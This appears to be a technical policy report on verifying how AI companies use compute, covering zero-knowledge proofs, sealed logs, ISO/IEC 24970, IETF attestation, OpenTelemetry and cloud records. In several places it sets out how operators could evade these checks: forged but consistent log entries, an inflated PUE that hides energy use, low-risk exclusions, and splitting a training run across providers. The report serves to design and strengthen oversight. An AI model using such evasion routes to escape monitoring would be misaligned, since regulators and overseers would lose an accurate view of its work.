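With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator runs the test on its own machines and shows mathematically that the secret data gave the stated result. The verifier never handles the weights or prompts, so nobody has to guard a shared facility. Both sides must trust the mathematics and the software that implements it. The verifier also needs taps or some other independent evidence, because an operator could produce a valid proof about work its chips never did.

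Generating the proofs takes a lot of computation. The zkLLM system needs 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya argues that this is fast enough to check a random sample of requests. A hundred chips, or 0.05% of a 200,000-chip fleet, could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

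Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need 1,000 chips for the same assurance, assuming proving time grows with the square root of the model's size. By that rule, proving one request to a 70-billion-parameter model would take about half an hour. *Seal, Then Sample* reported 13.9 hours for only a partial proof with a different system, so the estimate for large models may be too low. zkLLM also proves a whole-number approximation of the model, which may not match the chip's exact output, and it reveals the model's architecture.

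Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to prove facts about training that avoids both problems. The operator first publishes a combined hash of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. At every training step, the operator hashes six intermediate results in each layer, while taps hash the traffic between servers. The auditor chooses a step, and the operator re-runs it from saved weights. The operator then proves that randomly selected numbers in the results follow from the committed inputs. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, the chance that 4,605 selections miss all of them is about 1 in 10²⁰.

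The design would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of a training run like Llama 3.1 405B with a $100 million budget, mostly because the chips must give identical results each time. A typical set of challenges would cost another $326,000. Proving one complete training step would take seven hours on 1,024 chips, so auditors would mostly ask for proofs of smaller pieces. Only the slowdown from making results identical was measured, using a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips.

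The 2026 design covers a narrow range of training:

| Kind of training | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token | Yes | The operator can specify every calculation beforehand |
| Pre-training a mixture-of-experts model | No | The model chooses which parameters to use during the run |
| Reinforcement learning | No | The model generates its own training data |
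| Training across several data centers | No | Different parties may control the connections |
| Training that splits a layer among chips in one server | Partly | The taps cannot record traffic inside the server |

Most frontier models use a mixture of experts, and reinforcement learning is now an important part of their training, so the design would miss much of what a regulator wants to know. It also suits experiments poorly, because researchers constantly change the code that the operator would have to specify beforehand. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the missing cases could be added without a new design.

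They are more worried about the backward pass. Nobody has proved one in a chip's own number format for a language model with even a million parameters, and they say a failure there would force them to redesign the protocol. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, or until mid-2029.

### What the answers give away

The answers that leave the facility can reveal a secret. Suppose a verifier wants to know the size of a model that has fewer than a trillion parameters. It asks whether the model has more than 500 billion. If the answer is yes, it asks whether the model has more than 750 billion, and if no, more than 250 billion. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow the size to within a billion parameters. A zero-knowledge proof does not prevent this, because it hides everything except the answers.

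If each answer has *m* possible values, then *n* answers can reveal at most

*n* × log₂ *m* bits.

Cankaya cites a protocol called *Agentic Witnessing*, in which an AI inspector reads private files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits. A verifier that received a separate answer for each of 3,200 records a day could learn up to 6,400 bits a day. A 2,000-character page of hyperparameters is about 16,000 bits, so it could leak in three days. If the verifier received only one combined answer a day, leaking the same page would take 22 years.

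A query limit should therefore restrict the number of answers the verifier receives, not the number of records it tests. The verifier needs thousands of samples to find rare cheating, but a single answer can cover them all. The verifier would get more detail only after a failure, in steps agreed in advance by both sides.

A verifier could reach these maximum rates only by choosing its questions freely, which fixing the questions in advance prevents. If the question is always whether every sampled model was on the approved list, an honest operator's answer is always yes, and the verifier learns almost nothing else. But fixing the questions also prevents the verifier from using better tests invented later. One compromise is for the secure computers to run only programs that both sides have signed.

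Some answers have to be numbers, and rounding makes them less revealing. A share of compute given to a hundredth of a percentage point has 10,001 possible values, or about 13 bits. Rounded to the nearest five points, it has 21 values, or about 4 bits. But the verifier can get around rounding by asking overlapping questions. Suppose it learns that all projects together used 812,000 GPU-hours, and that all except one used 731,000, both rounded to the nearest thousand. The remaining project must have used between 80,000 and 82,000. The rules therefore have to fix the categories and time periods as well as the rounding.

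The zero-knowledge training design has a similar weakness. To enforce a limit on training compute, each proof includes a public running total of FLOP. Anyone who also knows how many tokens the model processes per step can work out its approximate size, just as they could from the totals that companies report to regulators. A proof that showed only whether the total was below the limit would reveal less.

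Faults can leak information too. If the verifier rigs its computer to give a wrong result, the three computers' results don't match and no answer leaves the facility. The verifier learns one bit from the missing answer. Cankaya suggests agreeing on how many such faults to allow before someone investigates.

### How long to keep sealed records

In Cankaya's system, both sides keep the hashes and the operator keeps the original data. For 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of hashes would take at most 200 petabytes and a year of traffic at most 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. Most of the traffic is the same wrapper repeated around every token. The text alone, at 4 bytes per token, would take 25 petabytes. Hashing 100 packets together would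 reduce the hashes to 2 petabytes.

Training records take more storage. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping copies from the latest 100 steps, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest, takes 81 terabytes. To let an auditor test any of 100,000 steps, the operator would have to keep 81 petabytes or be able to replay the run exactly from occasional checkpoints.

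Storage costs are therefore not the main limit on how long operators keep records. Keeping records longer makes cheating riskier, because a false record must also pass any tests that verifiers develop later. But a thief can steal anything the operator keeps, including customers' prompts. Baker and colleagues suggest storing such data for perhaps only a few days if nobody finds a discrepancy.

They also suggest letting large customers store their own records, or exempting small ones. Exempting small customers would weaken compute accounting, because they might not notice if a smaller model than the declared one answered. Drawing the sample immediately would let the operator delete everything else sooner, but an operator that learned what had been chosen while the work was still under way might change its behavior.

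It makes sense to keep prompts for days and training records for years. An agreement would have to state these periods, because Cankaya's system counts missing data as a failed test.

### Precedents from nuclear and chemical inspections

The closest precedent for a log that stays with the operator is in the standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States must keep accounting and operating records for nuclear facilities for at least five years and let inspectors examine them. If a state considers certain design information especially sensitive, it can ask the agency to examine that information on the state's premises. The state then doesn't have to hand over a copy, as long as it keeps the information available for further examination.

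Arms-control treaties also provide for "managed access", in which inspectors enter a site under restrictions that protect its secrets. The IAEA's Additional Protocol of 1997 lets a state restrict access to protect commercial information if the agency can still obtain credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear activity. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives more specific rules for challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals, much as a sealed log limits the verifier to fixed answers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random to inspect. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a violation.

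Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so these rules have never been tested in a real dispute. Routine inspections provide better evidence that the practical arrangements can work. Baker and colleagues note that representatives of the inspected state have for decades accompanied nuclear inspectors throughout their visits, and an AI agreement could allow the same.

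Nuclear researchers have also built devices that analyze secret data and output only a simple result. CIVET, for example, measures radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. A warhead test applies fixed criteria to a physical object, and a fairly simple computer can run it. But AI verification may require judging what a piece of code or text is for, which takes much more complex machines. Cankaya observes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

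Nuclear inspectors also have lasting physical evidence to check. They can reweigh material and look for microscopic particles left by past work. A chip keeps no comparable trace of last month's training run, so an inspector who arrives later can check only what the taps and the operator recorded during the run.

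## ISO/IEC 24970 and other formal standards

Nuclear inspectors have another advantage because states report their material in agreed units and categories, so the IAEA can add up the figures. AI companies have no agreed way to report compute. If a company reserves 1,000 chips for ten hours and they are busy for seven, one engineer might honestly log 10,000 GPU-hours and another 7,000.

ISO/IEC 24970, a draft standard on logging the events of an AI system, is the closest that standards bodies have come to a compute log. Its entries could hold compute records, but the committee intended it to help companies monitor and investigate AI systems in use.

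### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies, and a joint subcommittee called SC 42 writes their standards on AI. Its experts circulate a committee draft until they reach a consensus. The result becomes a draft international standard (DIS), which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote (ISO, 2025). A confirmation vote on a final draft (FDIS) follows.

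Work on ISO/IEC 24970 began in March 2024, according to the German standards body's catalogue entry (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*). The vote on the draft closed in February 2026, according to the Serbian institute's entry (ISS, *ISO/IEC DIS 24970*). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the text had just reached the final-draft stage.

ISO does not appear to have published ISO/IEC 24970 yet. StandICT.eu's European catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still described it as a final draft in early December 2026. In November, DIN was already using the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still listed the German edition as a project. Catalogues can be weeks out of date, so ISO may have published the standard recently.

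The project took more than two years to get this far. At the same pace, a compute-log standard begun today would reach its final vote in early 2029, nearly two years after the compute cap in California's SB 27 would take effect. ISO and IEC can move faster by adopting a specification that another organization has already written. For example, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — OASIS Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) v2.0 Specification* (2025) is a format for security warnings that OASIS, an industry consortium, wrote and ISO and IEC adopted whole. AI companies and auditors could likewise write a compute-log specification and test it on real clusters before submitting it.

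Outsiders have trouble following the usual standards process. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing European projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission for more openness, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Secrecy would be a particular weakness for a compute log, since outside researchers are often the ones who find loopholes.

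### Vocabulary, data fields and certificates

A compute log can be compatible with an ISO standard in the weak sense of using the same vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) provides such a vocabulary, listing the information that people may need about an AI system and describing what each item means. If a similar document defined a GPU-hour, the two engineers above would know whether to count idle time.

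A shared information model specifies the fields, the kind of data in each field and the links between entries, so a verifier could load two companies' logs into the same program and add up the GPU-hours without converting the data first.

Auditable conformity means that the standard contains requirements, which ISO marks with "shall", and that an auditor can check whether a company meets them. The auditor typically examines the company's procedures and a sample of its records. Such an audit is useful, but certifying a logging procedure does not show that the log entries are true.

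ISO/IEC 24970 contains requirements, but its information model is only an example. Two companies could therefore both conform to the standard and still produce logs that no single program can read.

### Events and entries in ISO/IEC 24970

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) is the version that went to a vote in November 2025, and the committee may have changed details since. It sorts the reasons for a log entry into three groups. Some entries come from ordinary operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs and users' requests. Others come from automated monitoring, for example when a program detects an attack, unwanted bias or model drift (a gradual change in the model's performance). The rest come from human oversight. A bank might log each application its loan-scoring system refused and each time an employee overruled the system.

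An entry can have five components. The table shows how they would fit the bank's system and how an operator might adapt them to a training job like the one in Dean and Larsen's sample ledger.

| Component | Loan-scoring system | Training job |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Time of the refusal | Time the job ended |
| Source identifier | The scoring model | The cluster and job number |
| Event code | Inference event | A new code for a finished job |
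| Payload | The application and its score | Chip type, 96,000 GPU-hours, hash of the code |
| Severity | High if an employee overruled the system | Little use |

The payload can hold almost anything, including structured data, a written note or a screenshot, so the format extends easily to new workloads. Under clause 5.8, the company must document the data structures it uses, so an auditor can at least work out what the fields mean.

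Clause 6.1 requires the company to consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which to log, and to explain and justify its criteria. Selecting events by risk makes sense for the bank, which would otherwise store huge numbers of uninteresting records. According to the draft, logging also costs money and can slow a system down.

But selecting events by risk is incompatible with compute accounting, which has to count low-risk jobs as well as high-risk ones. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips runs 100,000 small experiments a year, averaging 500 GPU-hours each, and leaves them all out of the log as low-risk. The log would be missing 50 million GPU-hours, or about 6% of the year's total, which is enough for almost nine training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at the rate used in the section on power readings. A verifier could not tell whether the missing time went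 to small experiments or to a training run of that size.

Clause 5.7.1, on security and privacy, requires the company to identify the measures needed to protect the log's integrity and confidentiality. The company must also consider the different purposes for which people use the log, since a developer, a tester and a company running the service may need to see different information. A separate clause covers access for third parties, users and providers.

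The draft also covers de-identification, the removal of details that link data to whoever or whatever it concerns. Its definition includes organizations, devices and software as well as people, so a company could remove the name of a customer or a cluster. This helps only a little with trade secrets, because a model's architecture or learning rate is just as valuable to a competitor without the company's name attached.

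### Training, compute and false entries

ISO/IEC 24970 allows for logs of training but concentrates on later stages. Clause 5.5 states that logging can take place during design and testing as well as deployment, and clause 5.7.2 covers performance data "from the initial development to the end of the retirement stage". Subclause 7.3.5 covers logging model development for auditability. However, the draft defines auditability in terms of evidence about the "operation and use" of an AI system. Its scope is events in AI systems, and a failed experiment may never become part of one. An operator could reasonably use the standard for a pre-training run, but it would be a poor basis for demanding a record of every experiment.

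ISO/IEC 24970 largely omits amounts of compute. Its definitions, general requirements and list of typical log contents do not mention FLOP, GPU-hours or chip types. The closest items in that list are memory usage and user load, which can appear in a log as background information. Clause 5.8 mentions processing power, but as one of the resource constraints that a company has to explain in its technical documentation. None of the listed triggers for logging is the start or end of a computing job. An operator could record GPU-hours in the payload, but would have to decide for itself how to count them.

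The draft also gives outsiders no reliable way to detect a false entry. Clause 6.1 requires logging functions to represent events accurately. Clause 5.5 describes integrity checking as making sure that data is "accurate, complete and has not been tampered with", but lists it only as something logging *can* include. In both cases, the company does the checking. The general requirements don't call for a third party to hold a commitment to the log, or for anyone to compare the log with an independent meter.

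An outsider with access to the log could still find some errors. Clause 5.7 requires traceability between entries where managing risk calls for it, and clause 6.2 recommends putting entries in the order the events happened. Checking entries against each other might reveal a reply with no request, or a job that ended before it started, but a careful forger could invent a whole series of consistent entries.

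### Article 12 and the European standard

ISO standards are voluntary, but a law can give companies a reason to follow one. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after it goes on sale, and let the organizations that use it monitor its operation. Article 12 comes closest to measuring compute in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, which requires the log to include the start and end time of each use.

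The EU has asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that turn such duties into technical requirements. Once the EU publishes a reference to one of these "harmonised" standards in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a European standard can refer to an international one or adopt it in full.

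The European logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is a separate document that refers to the international one. It went to national members for comment in May 2026. VDE, a German technology association, reports that the draft covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and what to tell users in the instructions. It also has special provisions for remote biometric identification. According to Smith, ISO supplies the technical specification and the European standard maps it onto the Act. This arrangement is based on the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which ISO and CEN avoid writing the same standard twice.

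Neither text was final in June, and EN 18229-1 still has to go through a formal vote, which CEN holds after the comments. According to CEN's *Formal Vote*, a text counts as ratified one month after CEN circulates a positive result. Portail Qualité's *fiche technique ai act standards*, from Luxembourg, lists EN 18229-1 as under development.

Delays like this have already changed the law. CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of April 2025 for the whole set of standards on high-risk systems and then another of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal name of the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the late standards as one reason why complying with the Act had been harder than expected. The new dates are:

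| Kind of high-risk system | Examples | Article 12 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in Annex III | Hiring, education, credit, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The first of these dates was originally 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

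Regulators will not get a compute log from Article 12, even when it applies. If a company builds a hiring tool on another company's language model, the tool's log might show how it ranked each applicant, but it would contain nothing about the chips that trained the model. The model's developer has to account for training compute only under the separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act also lets providers delete a high-risk system's logs after six months unless another rule requires them to be kept longer, and a verifier might not discover a suspicious training run until much later.

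### Training efficiency, chips and management systems

ISO and IEC also publish documents with fewer obligations than a full standard. A technical specification (TS) covers a subject that is still developing, and a technical report (TR) only provides information.

ISO/IEC TS 42112:2026 gives guidance on making the training of machine-learning models more efficient. Following it requires measuring both the work done and the resources used. Common definitions of those measurements could help a compute log, particularly if they specified how to count repeated operations. But the guidance does not require anyone to keep records of training runs, and it gives outsiders no way to check such records. Efficiency figures are also among those that companies most want to keep secret.

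ISO/IEC TR 17903:2024 is an overview of the chips used for machine learning. Its terms could be used to describe chips in a compute log, which would help a company convert GPU-hours on different chips into a common unit. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements that an auditor could enforce, including any for logging what the chips did.

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is different because companies can be certified to it. It describes a management system, the policies and procedures by which an organization controls its use of AI. It applies to organizations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems, according to SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition of the European version.

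Two of its controls come close to requiring a compute log. Control A.4.5 requires the organization to document the computing resources it uses for an AI system. A company could satisfy this with a description of its hardware, without stating how many hours each job took. Control A.6.2.8 requires the organization to decide at which stages to keep event logs. At a minimum, it must keep them while the system is in use, so training logs are optional. A company can also leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

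ISO/IEC 42001 certification involves an outside auditor, who could notice that a company fails to follow its own logging procedure. But the auditor doesn't need to account for every chip and would have little reason to compare the logs with a power meter. The standard might work best for making sure that someone inside the company is responsible for the compute log and regularly reviews it.

### Standards for energy use

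ISO's work on AI energy use is mostly about environmental impact. ISO/IEC TR 20226:2025 surveys the subject, and Portail Qualité lists a 2025 European report on environmentally sustainable AI. Older standards for data centers and software provide more exact measures, and some could support compute accounting.

ISO/IEC 30134-2 defines power usage effectiveness (PUE) as

PUE = energy used by the whole data center / energy used by its computing equipment.

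A verifier could use power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total energy use to its computers' energy use, to remove cooling from a building meter's reading. If the meter shows 12 gigawatt-hours and the PUE is 1.2, the computers used 10 gigawatt-hours. The verifier would still have to convert that energy into operations, with the twofold uncertainty that Kimpson and colleagues found. The operator normally calculates its own PUE, and by claiming 1.5 instead of 1.2, it could make the computers appear to have used 8 gigawatt-hours, hiding a fifth of their energy use.

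ISO/IEC 21031:2024 measures the carbon emissions of software:

score = (*E* × *I* + *M*) / *R*.

*E* is the energy the software uses, *I* is the emissions per unit of energy, *M* is a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and *R* is a unit of service, such as one request. A reader can't recover the total energy from an average per request, so a company could publish this score without revealing much, but the score is of little use to a verifier who needs the total. The inputs would be more helpful, since *E* could go straight into a compute log. The method could also be applied to training if *R* were one training run.

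### Signed evidence from the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards and publishes them for free. Its relevant work is mostly about proving where a record came from and whether anyone has changed it. The lack of such proof is the main gap in ISO/IEC 24970.

In 2023, an IETF group on remote attestation published RFC 9334, an architecture in which a device produces signed evidence about itself, such as which software it has loaded. A separate service compares the evidence with the expected values and signs a result. A regulator, for example, can then rely on the result without seeing the evidence. The IETF calls this service the "verifier", a term that has a different meaning in compute-verification proposals.

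This arrangement protects confidentiality well if both sides trust the service. It is also easy to extend, because the related token format, RFC 9711, packages the evidence as a list of claims, and developers can define new ones. A chip might sign claims about its type, its hours of use and the hash of the program it ran. The signature would show that the claims came from the chip, but they are only as reliable as the chip itself. This dependence on the chip is also the main difficulty with confidential computing.

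Another IETF project, SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), deals with records after someone has signed them. A company signs a statement and sends it to a "transparency service", which adds it to a log that can only grow and returns a receipt. Anyone with the receipt can later confirm that the statement was in the log. If the company tried to replace an entry or show different versions to two regulators, the receipts would reveal it.

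The statement can be just a hash, so the company does not have to reveal the entry itself. SCITT also works with any kind of content, so it can cover training checkpoints, inference records and future workloads. A receipt prevents the company from disowning the statement if other evidence later contradicts it but, like any commitment, does not show that the statement is true.

A verifier may need to see only part of an entry. The IETF's *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* allows this by replacing each sensitive field with a hash of its value and a random number, as the opening section recommended. The company signs the resulting entry and can later show an auditor the chip type and GPU-hours while keeping the dataset's name hidden. The auditor can confirm that the revealed values match what the company signed.

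### Records of AI agents' conversations

The draft *Verifiable Agent Conversations* applies signed records to AI agents. It proposes a common structure for agents' histories, which different companies' agents store in different forms. A record can include the instructions an agent received, its replies and its calls to tools, such as a command to run a program. A signature protects the record from later changes.

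This format would suit the part of a compute ledger that covers research by agents. If an agent launched an experiment, the record would show the command, and an auditor could trace it to the entry for the chips that ran the experiment. The format would be of little use for pre-training, because it records conversations, and a pre-training run is weeks of computation on thousands of chips. It does not itself record chip time, so the operator would need to link it to another log that does.

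A research agent's conversation is harder to keep confidential than a log of GPU-hours because it can contain source code, results and plans for the next experiment. Signing the text doesn't hide it, so the operator would have to encrypt it or register only its hash.

The draft also has no authority as a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. A company that built its compute log on one would risk the format changing or disappearing.

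### OpenTelemetry

Many companies already use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides a common way of recording what software does. It handles three kinds of data: traces, which follow one request through a system; metrics, which are measurements such as memory use over time; and logs. A trace consists of "spans", each with a start time, an end time and usually a pointer to the span that caused it. These pointers closely resemble the ones in Dean and Larsen's ledger.

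The project also publishes standard names for common fields. The fields for generative AI include the model and the numbers of input and output tokens, and those for hardware include a chip's utilization, memory use and power draw. An operator could therefore use software it may already run to record much of an inference entry and several of the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training. The names for generative AI are still under development, so an auditor would have to record which version a company used.

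Adding a new workload is simple because a company can create its own fields, but two companies may create different fields for the same information. One might record a job's purpose as "rl" and another as "post-training", and an auditor would have to work out whether they meant the same thing.

OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and replies by default because they often contain private information. Companies can also delete or hash fields before the data leaves their systems. But the ordinary hashing adds no random number, so a rival could recover a project name or chip type by hashing likely values and looking for a match.

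A more serious problem is that companies often save storage by keeping only a sample of their traces, perhaps one in 100. A sample is enough to find out why a service is slow, but a verifier can't use it to add up a company's GPU-hours. Metrics are safer for this purpose because the software can total them before it discards any traces. OpenTelemetry also has no built-in way to prove that an operator hasn't changed the data. An operator could add one by registering a hash of each day's records with a service like SCITT's.

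### NIST's draft on documentation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to speed up the formal process. Under its "zero drafts" project, it collects public comments and writes an early version of a standard that it can then offer to a body such as ISO. One of these drafts covers documentation for AI models and datasets. Researchers outside the standards bodies can therefore suggest fields for compute before the formal work begins.

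Documentation of this kind describes a finished model or dataset in one place. A section on training could include the total FLOP, chip type and GPU-hours, and developers could add sections for new training methods. The format is less suited to recording abandoned experiments or the compute used to serve customers, because many experiments never produce a documented model and many customer jobs use the same one.

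A developer can protect trade secrets by keeping a full record for its own staff and publishing a shorter version. Readers of the shorter version have to trust that it matches the full one. With selective disclosure, the developer could later prove that the published GPU-hours match its internal record.

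## How the approaches compare and what a common format could contain

No existing standard or proposal covers everything a verifier might want to know about a company's computing. The table compares the six approaches with ISO/IEC 24970 as they stood in early December 2026.

| Approach | What it records | Workloads it fits | Claim it supports | What it reveals | Whom one must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
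| Compute totals | FLOP used to train each model | Pre-training | A model is above or below a threshold | Model size or efficiency, if a second figure is known | The company | In force in the EU |
| Ledger of every workload | GPU-hours, chips, user and purpose of each job | All, but experiments are hard to classify | How a company divides its compute | Projects and priorities, to the auditor | The auditor and whoever counts the chips | Design published in November 2026 |
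| Chip and power readings | Power draw, memory use and similar signals | Large training runs, steady inference | A chip was training, serving or idle | Timing of jobs; architecture, if readings are fast | Whoever controls the sensor | Tests on a few chips |
| Training transcripts | Code, data, seeds and checkpoints | Pre-training, fine-tuning | The declared training produced the model | Almost everything, unless sealed | Whoever re-runs the training | Tests on small models |
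| Replayable inference records | Prompt, reply, seed, software and batch size | Customer service, rollouts | The declared model wrote a reply | Weights, kernels and sampled prompts | Whoever re-runs the requests | Works in tests; one commercial service |
| Sealed logs | Hashes of data that the operator keeps | Inference; training with more equipment | Sampled work passed an agreed test | The answers | Each side trusts its own devices | Parts exist, but no complete system |
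| ISO/IEC 24970 | Events that the company selects by risk | AI systems in use | The company follows a logging procedure | Depends on the fields it chooses | The company and its auditor | Final draft |

The approaches that require the least trust in the operator are generally the furthest from routine use.

### Shared fields and real conflicts

Four facts recur in these records: when the work ran, which chips did it, what the operator says it was for, and which model it produced or used. Only the ledger has fields for all four, and its model field is blank for research jobs. Power readings give the time and the chip, but not the stated purpose or the model.

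A company could fill many of these gaps by giving each job a number and using that number in every record. An auditor who had doubts about job 4417 in the ledger could then pull the power readings for its chips and ask for the transcript with the same number.

Some of the conflicts are harder to resolve. The EU's compute total excludes repeated operations but a power reading includes them, so a format needs two FLOP fields, one with repeated operations and one without. Rollouts look like inference in sensor readings but count as capabilities research in Dean and Larsen's ledger, so the format should record the type of computation separately from its purpose.

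A log also can't be both complete and detailed at a reasonable cost. ISO/IEC 24970 lets companies omit low-risk events, so its logs can be incomplete. Compute accounting works better if every job has a short entry and only some jobs also need a detailed record.

### The case for an accounting standard

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues for a compute accounting standard by comparing compute with money. A company can have accounts at several banks and still keep one set of books, because generally accepted accounting principles specify how to record each item. But a company that rents chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft has to reconcile their different tracking tools. In some large companies, even divisions measure compute differently from one another.

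CSET expects a standard to help companies manage their budgets and measure their environmental impact. Researchers could also study who has access to compute, and a company could tell when a model had become large enough to need extra safeguards. Small companies could use ready-made tools instead of inventing their own. Many current tools only estimate compute, and others work only with a single vendor's products. CSET wants NIST, ISO and IEEE (an engineering association that also writes standards) to start from the methods large companies already use internally.

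Standardizing compute logs is harder than the comparison with financial accounting suggests. A dollar has the same value in every account, but an hour on a new chip provides more computation than an hour on an old one. Financial accounts are also credible partly because auditors check them and courts punish fraud. CSET's proposal is meant for honest companies that count differently, and it does not discuss trade secrets or deliberate deception. It would settle the disagreement between the two engineers in the previous section, who counted idle time differently, but it would not detect false reports.

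### Records that cloud providers already keep

A second party often has its own record of a company's computing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. Providers would keep records, check customers' statements and sometimes cut off customers who break the rules. The researchers call record keeping "highly feasible" because providers already collect most of the data:

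| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, bank card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Chips requested, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster readings | Power, traffic between machines | Yes | By altering the work, which probably slows it |
| Chip readings | Utilization, memory traffic | Some do | By altering the work, which probably slows it |
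| Contents of the work | Code, data, hyperparameters | No | – |

The billing data is the most useful for a compute log because it records the time and the chips used without relying on the operator. Heim and colleagues also propose that customers declare what they are doing, such as training several small models instead of one large one. The provider would compare the declaration with the readings and investigate unclear cases. Regulators could request summary figures, but the details would stay confidential unless regulators needed them for enforcement. Earlier classifiers distinguished types of AI work with about 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

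The proposal also covers companies that own their data centers. These companies could not avoid its requirements by calling their use internal, although their records would not be independent evidence.

A developer could also split a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP among four providers, each of which would see only 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard way so that someone can add up the pieces. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how to find them. The pieces might run one after another, each starting from the weights the last one produced, or at the same time with occasional exchanges of updates. Providers would report large jobs to a central body under a customer number instead of a name. They also track how much data enters and leaves each job, which could expose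 the transfer of partly trained weights.

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can handle the largest training runs and that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. The system is meant to slow evasion, since they do not expect to make it impossible. They would count it as a success if it stretched a hidden run to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

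American law has since moved much further towards identifying customers than towards recording what they run. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any transaction that could lead to the training of certain large AI models. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the rule's scope was incoherent, that it said too little about how to comply, and that it ignored how little some providers know about their customers. i2Coalition is an interested party, but its last objection is also a practical problem for a compute log, since a reseller may stand between the provider and the company using the chips. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's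 database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

A different rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. Data centers must investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. Since 2009, the US government had held that renting out computing power fell outside its export controls, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

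Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as a "total processing performance" of 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one, so a provider cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across them.

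The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, so a provider relying on the exemption needs evidence of what its customer's chips were doing. Apart from this exemption, the rule depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, so a provider could probably comply without recording any training runs. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

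### Fixed fields and open categories

If every company has to fill in the same fields, an auditor can compare companies and add up their figures, but fixed fields quickly become outdated. Heim and colleagues divided AI work into design, training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning) and deployment. Less than three years later, Dean and Larsen divided it into R&D, customers' inference, internal inference and monitoring. A coding agent that writes and launches experiments fits easily into the newer list but not the older one, so a law that had fixed the categories in 2024 would already need an amendment.

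Fixed fields can also force companies to disclose facts that nobody needs. For example, checking a rule about the share of compute used for research does not require knowing how many tokens a model produced. If the format makes the token count compulsory, it reveals the company's serving efficiency unnecessarily.

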